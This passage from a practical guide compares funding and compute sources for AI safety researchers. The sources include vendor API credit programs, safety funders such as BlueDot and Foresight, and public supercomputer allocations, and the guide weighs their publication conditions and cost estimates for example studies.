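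Cohere Labs requires projects to serve the public benefit or open science. Its main focus areas are education, healthcare, climate change and sustainability, and it mentions AI safety only in its FAQ. The safety topics listed there are bias, explainability, hallucinations, toxicity and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The list also includes values alignment (making a model's behaviour match people's expectations and values) and safety in languages other than English. An applicant could combine safety with a main focus area, for instance by testing whether Cohere's models give equally safe medical advice in Swahili and English.

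It is unclear whether an unaffiliated researcher can get a grant. The eligibility rule is about the project and does not mention the applicant's employer, but Cohere Labs says the program is for "academic partners, civic and public impact organizations". The past grantees in a summary by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, worked at universities in Finland, Britain and Argentina. An independent researcher should ask Cohere Labs before applying. Working with someone at an eligible organisation is more dependable, because grantees can add outside collaborators to the account.

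### Cohere's conditions on safety research

Grantees working on AI safety must report any vulnerabilities they find to Cohere "unconditionally and immediately". They must also send Cohere Labs their papers, datasets and other outputs at least four weeks before publication.

There is a good case for giving Cohere four weeks' notice before publishing. If a researcher finds a prompt that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, publishing it at once would let others use it before the company can respond. In what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately and publishes after it has had time to fix the problem. This need not delay a paper much, since a researcher could send Cohere the manuscript on the day it goes to a conference and post it publicly a month later.

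However, the rule somewhat limits the researcher's independence. "Unconditionally" means the researcher cannot hold back a report until Cohere promises to fix the flaw. The company also gets a month to prepare its response to an unfavourable paper before others can read it. The duty covers "any vulnerabilities" found in the research, with no exception for other companies' models. A researcher who finds that one attack works on models from Cohere and two competitors may have to tell Cohere about all three, and should warn the competitors at the same time.

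The most serious problem is that Cohere may be able to block a safety paper. Cohere Labs says that it generally requires no approval process for research findings, "except in cases involving AI safety or responsible AI". Its detailed instructions mention only notifying the company and sharing outputs. The exception may require nothing more than that, but it could also mean that safety papers need Cohere's permission.

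Cohere can reasonably ask for advance notice of a paper in exchange for free credit, but not for a veto. Before accepting a grant, a safety researcher should get written confirmation that Cohere may comment on a paper but cannot block it or delay it beyond the four-week notice period. Without that confirmation, it would be better to pay for the API with other funds, especially for a study that ranks Cohere's models against competitors'. Cohere Labs doesn't require grantees to acknowledge the grant, but a paper about Cohere's models should disclose the credit anyway.

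### How OpenAI's program compares

OpenAI also gives API credit for safety research. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and *Researcher Access Program application* page (as of June 2026) set out the terms.

| | Cohere Labs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | No stated amount | Up to $1,000 |
| Applicants | Academic partners, civic and public-impact organisations | People with an active affiliation to a university or other research organisation, and nonprofits that do research |
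| Reviews | Rolling | March, June, September and December |
| Expiry | Not stated | 12 months |

A thousand dollars is enough for a modest test of a model's behaviour. It covers 50,000 prompts at two cents each, including the replies. Grantees who need more have to apply again and describe their progress. Credit arrives about four to six weeks after a quarterly review ends, so a researcher who just misses one review could wait more than four months.

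OpenAI's program focuses more on safety than Cohere Labs' does. Its topics include alignment and misuse. The application portal also lists interpretability and robustness, but an interpretability project would have to work from the model's answers.

OpenAI does not exempt grantees from its usage policies. Attempts to make a model misbehave can look like real misuse, and a researcher whose account OpenAI suspends has to appeal through the help centre, so anyone planning such tests should keep a record of the approved proposal. OpenAI also has a sharing and publication policy, which applicants should read before agreeing a publication date with co-authors.

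OpenAI's eligibility rule is broader than NVIDIA's because a graduate student or an employee of a small research nonprofit can apply without a professor. It is also clearer than Cohere's. However, it excludes researchers with no affiliation, even though OpenAI says it especially wants to support people with limited financial and institutional resources. Credit stays with the institution named in the application, so a student who changes universities has to apply again.

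## Choosing between vendor grants, safety funders and cloud credits

A researcher with no university or employer can't get credit from OpenAI and couldn't apply to NVIDIA, but some organisations that fund AI safety will give individuals money to rent GPUs. University researchers can also apply for credit from cloud companies and time on public supercomputers.

### Safety funders

The 13 funders in the main table of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* are expected to roughly triple their giving, from about $570 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund, a grant-making platform, updated the bulletin on November 1, 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the total in both years, with $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. The totals are rough because some funders give to each other, so some money may be counted twice, and because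 two funders have no 2025 figure.

Very little of this money is open to someone who just needs GPU time, because most of the large funders choose their grantees themselves. Manifund marks only six of the 13 funders as taking general applications, and they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total.

The quickest of them is BlueDot Impact, which also runs AI safety courses. Its *Rapid Grants* are worth up to $20,000. As of November 24, 2026, the application took about 15 minutes and a decision about five days, and BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200. That total includes grants for travel, events and living costs as well as compute. In an earlier post, when it had made only 77 grants, BlueDot reported that most had paid for compute and API credits, typically a few hundred dollars at a time.

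BlueDot pays the grant as a lump sum. Recipients need written approval to change how they use the money and must send a short report within 60 days of finishing. People who have taken or taught a BlueDot course have a better chance of getting a grant. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia.

Manifund's digest includes other funders that individuals can approach. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund accepts proposals of one to three pages from any country, lists compute as an expense it covers, and aims to respond within 21 days. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and aims to respond in six to eight weeks, although it warned on its form in November that waits would be longer.

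Some funders provide hardware. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a cluster of 256 A100s for safety research, with staff to help users. In September 2025 it accepted new outside applications only from researchers with an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation. This rule may have changed since, and researchers can email CAIS to check. If it still applies, those without a Schmidt grant will have to wait, because all three of Schmidt's 2026 safety calls have closed.

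Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* are offices in San Francisco and Berlin with their own computing clusters. Applicants can ask for money, computing, office space or any combination of these, and grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight strongly prefers people who will spend time at a node. The latest round closed on October 31, 2026, with decisions expected about three months later. Its themes were local computing, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science, so an ordinary fine-tuning study might not have fit.

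Grantees must also release their code, data and outputs as open source. This could be a problem for safety research that produces working jailbreaks or a model without its safeguards, so an applicant planning such work should get a written exception before accepting the money.

### Cloud credits and supercomputer allocations

The most useful account of applying for academic computing is Idle Words' *How to apply for and get compute grants (for students)* (April 2026), by a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University. The student and some friends spent a total of two to three weeks writing applications and won more than 100,000 GPU hours, measured in A100s, which is enough to run eight A100s for about 1.4 years. If an H100 does 3.3 times as much work per hour, this equals about 30,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $90,000 to rent at the November 28 price of $2.95 an hour in EconoTimes'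 *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

This is one group's success, and the student doesn't mention how many applications failed. But the reason for ranking supercomputer allocations above cloud credits is easy to check. Credits run out quickly at commercial prices, so the same amount of application writing brings in less computing. According to Idle Words, Google Cloud gave research credits of up to $5,000 to faculty and postdocs and $1,000 to PhD students, while the cloud company Lambda gave about $2,000. Amazon Web Services listed H100s at $5.97 an hour in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. At that price, $1,000 buys about 168 hours, which isn't enough for Study B even before adding a margin.

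Users with an allocation share the machine and have to queue, so the student suggests keeping some cloud credits for experiments that must finish before a deadline.

For US institutions, the student recommends starting with ACCESS, a program funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) that allocates time on academic supercomputers. It has four tiers:

| ACCESS tier | Proposal | Who can lead it |
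|---|---|---|
| Explore | None | Graduate students and above |
| Discover | 1 page | Graduate students and above |
| Accelerate | 3 pages, reviewed by a panel | Postdocs and above |
| Maximize | 10 pages, reviewed by a panel | Postdocs and above |

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot requires a three-page application, and graduate students can apply with a letter from their adviser. Its start-up track takes about two weeks. International students at US institutions are eligible for both programs. These details come from the student's April summaries, so applicants should check the official rules. European researchers can try EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing program.

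Some public calls have minimum awards that are too large for a small study. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered UK researchers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, but no cash. The minimum was 250 times what Study B needs. The call had closed by September 28, 2026, according to the UK government's guidance, *AI open access call*.

### Is cash better than computing?

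*Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a nonprofit that would buy chips and share them among academic and nonprofit researchers. It argued that this would let good researchers work outside the big AI companies and would slow those companies slightly by using up chips they might have bought. A commenter asked why researchers would want time on one organisation's cluster when they could have dollars to spend on any cloud, or on something other than computing.

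One reply was that GPU time could become much more expensive if AI systems learn to automate valuable research. A fixed sum of money or credit would then buy fewer hours, while someone who already owned the hardware would keep the same number. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the hourly price of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. A cash grant budgeted at the first price would have bought 18% fewer hours at the second.

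This is a good argument for awards measured in GPU hours, but it doesn't apply to cloud credits, which lose buying power just as cash does. It also matters less for small projects, where researchers can cover the risk by asking for a little extra money. Researchers also can't always save donated hours until prices rise, since NVIDIA's hours expired after six months.

*Just Compute* also raises the concern that researchers might be unable to get GPUs at all. This happened in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity was sold out. A cash grant would not have helped anyone who couldn't find a GPU to rent. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* makes a similar case for owning hardware, and adds that renting can expose a project's data. But someone has to run the machines, and *Just Compute* concedes that operating a data centre would probably involve too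 much overhead.

The author still thought that specialising in computing would make grants efficient to administer and easier to explain to donors, most of whom lack the time or expertise to choose projects. These advantages mainly help donors. Researchers benefit if the cluster comes with technical support, as CAIS's does, but they can't spend part of the grant on storage, API calls or their own time.

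Vendor compute can also come with restrictions on publishing. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions*, dated August 24, 2026, researchers who receive Tinker credit need the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions the company. Grantees also give the company a permanent licence to use their results, including to train its own models. The approval requirement is a clearer veto than anything in Cohere's terms, and a safety researcher should try to negotiate it away. BlueDot and Foresight list no such requirement for their cash grants.

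There seems to be no survey of which kind of support safety researchers prefer. The evidence is limited to a few personal accounts, the acknowledgements in papers and funders' tallies of their grants. BlueDot's tally shows demand for small sums to buy computing, but the program originally focused on such requests, so the tally can't show what applicants would have chosen if any kind of support had been available.

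### How one team combined its sources

Researchers can combine support from several programs. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for choosing which examples to use in safety training. Training on about 30,000 of 259,000 examples recovered most of the safety gains from using the full set. The paper acknowledges support from NVIDIA's Academic Grant Program, Foresight's nodes, Amazon Research Awards and the NSF. The researchers also had two ACCESS allocations on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, and help from the NAIRR Pilot and CloudBank, which gives researchers access to commercial clouds.

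The acknowledgements don't give amounts or link each source to an experiment, so some of this support may have paid for people or for other work. Even with all these sources, the team considered full training impractical for its largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and used LoRA instead.

One of the authors is an independent researcher, so joining a university team is a realistic way for someone without an affiliation to work on a project with this kind of support.

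### The options side by side

The dates in this table show when each set of terms applied.

| Option | Who may apply | Size | Time to a decision | Use and conditions | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face ZeroGPU | Anyone, with a PRO account | 40 minutes a day | None | Short tasks in Gradio Spaces | August 2026, open |
| Hugging Face community grant | Owner of a Space | One upgraded Space | Not stated | Working demonstrations only | July 2026, open |
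| NVIDIA Academic Grant Program | Full-time faculty at universities that award PhDs | Up to 30,000 H100 hours | About 3 months after the quarter ends | Use within 6 months; NVIDIA models where possible | March 2026 terms; closed in June |
| Cohere Catalyst Grants | Academic, civic and public-impact organisations | Not stated | Rolling | Cohere's API only; 4 weeks' notice before publication | Undated, open |
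| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | People at research organisations | Up to $1,000 in credit | Quarterly | OpenAI's API only; expires after 12 months | June 2026, open |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Adults, including individuals; most government employees excluded | Up to $50,000 in credit | About 1 week after the deadline | Tinker only; company approves many publications | August 2026 terms; closed September 25 |
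| BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants | Individuals, outside the excluded countries | Up to $20,000 in cash | About 5 days | Agreed purpose; short final report | November 24, 2026, open |
| CAIS cluster | Schmidt Sciences safety grantees | Share of 256 A100s | Not stated | Machine-learning safety | September 2025; check |
| Foresight Institute nodes | Individuals, teams and organisations | $30,000–100,000, plus computing | About 3 months | Open-source results; in-person work preferred | Closed October 31, 2026 |
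| Google Cloud research credits | Faculty, postdocs and PhD students | $1,000–5,000 | Rolling | Google Cloud only | April 2026, from Idle Words |
| ACCESS | Researchers at US institutions | Four tiers | Fastest for Explore | Shared machines with queues | April 2026, from Idle Words |
| NAIRR Pilot | Researchers at US institutions | Varies | About 2 weeks for the start-up track | AI research | April 2026, from Idle Words |

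### An unaffiliated researcher with Pilot A

This researcher doesn't need a grant. Pilot A takes about seven minutes on an H100, which costs about 33 cents at the November price. Filling in BlueDot's form would take twice as long as the run. Setting up the software and storage will take far longer.

A month of Hugging Face PRO would also be enough, and NDIF is free if it hosts a suitable model. Applying for money makes sense only if the pilot leads to a larger study.

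### The same researcher with Study B

Study B's 200 GPU hours would cost $590 at $2.95 an hour. A 50% margin for failed runs brings the total to 300 hours and $885. The researcher may have to pay more than the average price. In mid-October, the median advertised price was $3.53, while transactions averaged $2.74 on one index, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $3.53, the 300 hours would cost about $1,060.

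A BlueDot Rapid Grant of about $1,200 would cover this and leave some money for storage. It is well below the program's average grant, and the researcher could have an answer within a week. BlueDot wants evidence that an applicant can make progress, so the application should include the results of Pilot A, a timing test on two cards and the calculation behind the 300 hours. A researcher in India or another excluded country could try the GTR fund instead.

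Tinker credits might also suit Study B if Thinking Machines opens another round. Individuals can apply, and Thinking Machines lists safeguards that survive later fine-tuning among its preferred topics. The researcher would first have to settle the question of publication approval and check that Tinker can update all of a model's parameters.

If the study grows into a longer project, a fellowship may provide more than a small grant. Anthropic gives its safety fellows about $15,000 a month for compute, enough for roughly 5,000 H100 hours at the November price, and doesn't require a PhD. Its researchers also mentor fellows closely, so the fellowship suits people who want to work with the company better than those who want to study it independently.

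### A professor's group needing 20,000 hours

Renting 20,000 H100 hours would cost $59,000 at $2.95 an hour, or about $119,000 at AWS's October price. NVIDIA's program is closed, so a US group should start with a supercomputer allocation. The program would otherwise have been a natural choice, since 20,000 hours is two-thirds of its maximum and eight GPUs could finish the work in 104 days.

A student could request an ACCESS Explore allocation now and use it for timing tests. The professor could then use the measurements in a three-page Accelerate or NAIRR proposal. The request must specify the GPU model, because work that takes 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s would take about 66,000 on A100s.

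A group in Europe could try EuroHPC. In the UK, the last Isambard-AI call has closed, and it was too large for this project anyway. Researchers at the universities covered by NVIDIA's UK pledge could ask their institution how to get a share.

As a fallback, a cash grant from Foresight could cover the whole cost if a new round opens and the project fits its themes, but the professor should first ask how much the university will charge for overhead. Foresight caps overhead at 10% of direct costs, which would bring a $59,000 budget up to $64,900. If the university charges more, the group will have to negotiate a waiver or find the difference elsewhere.
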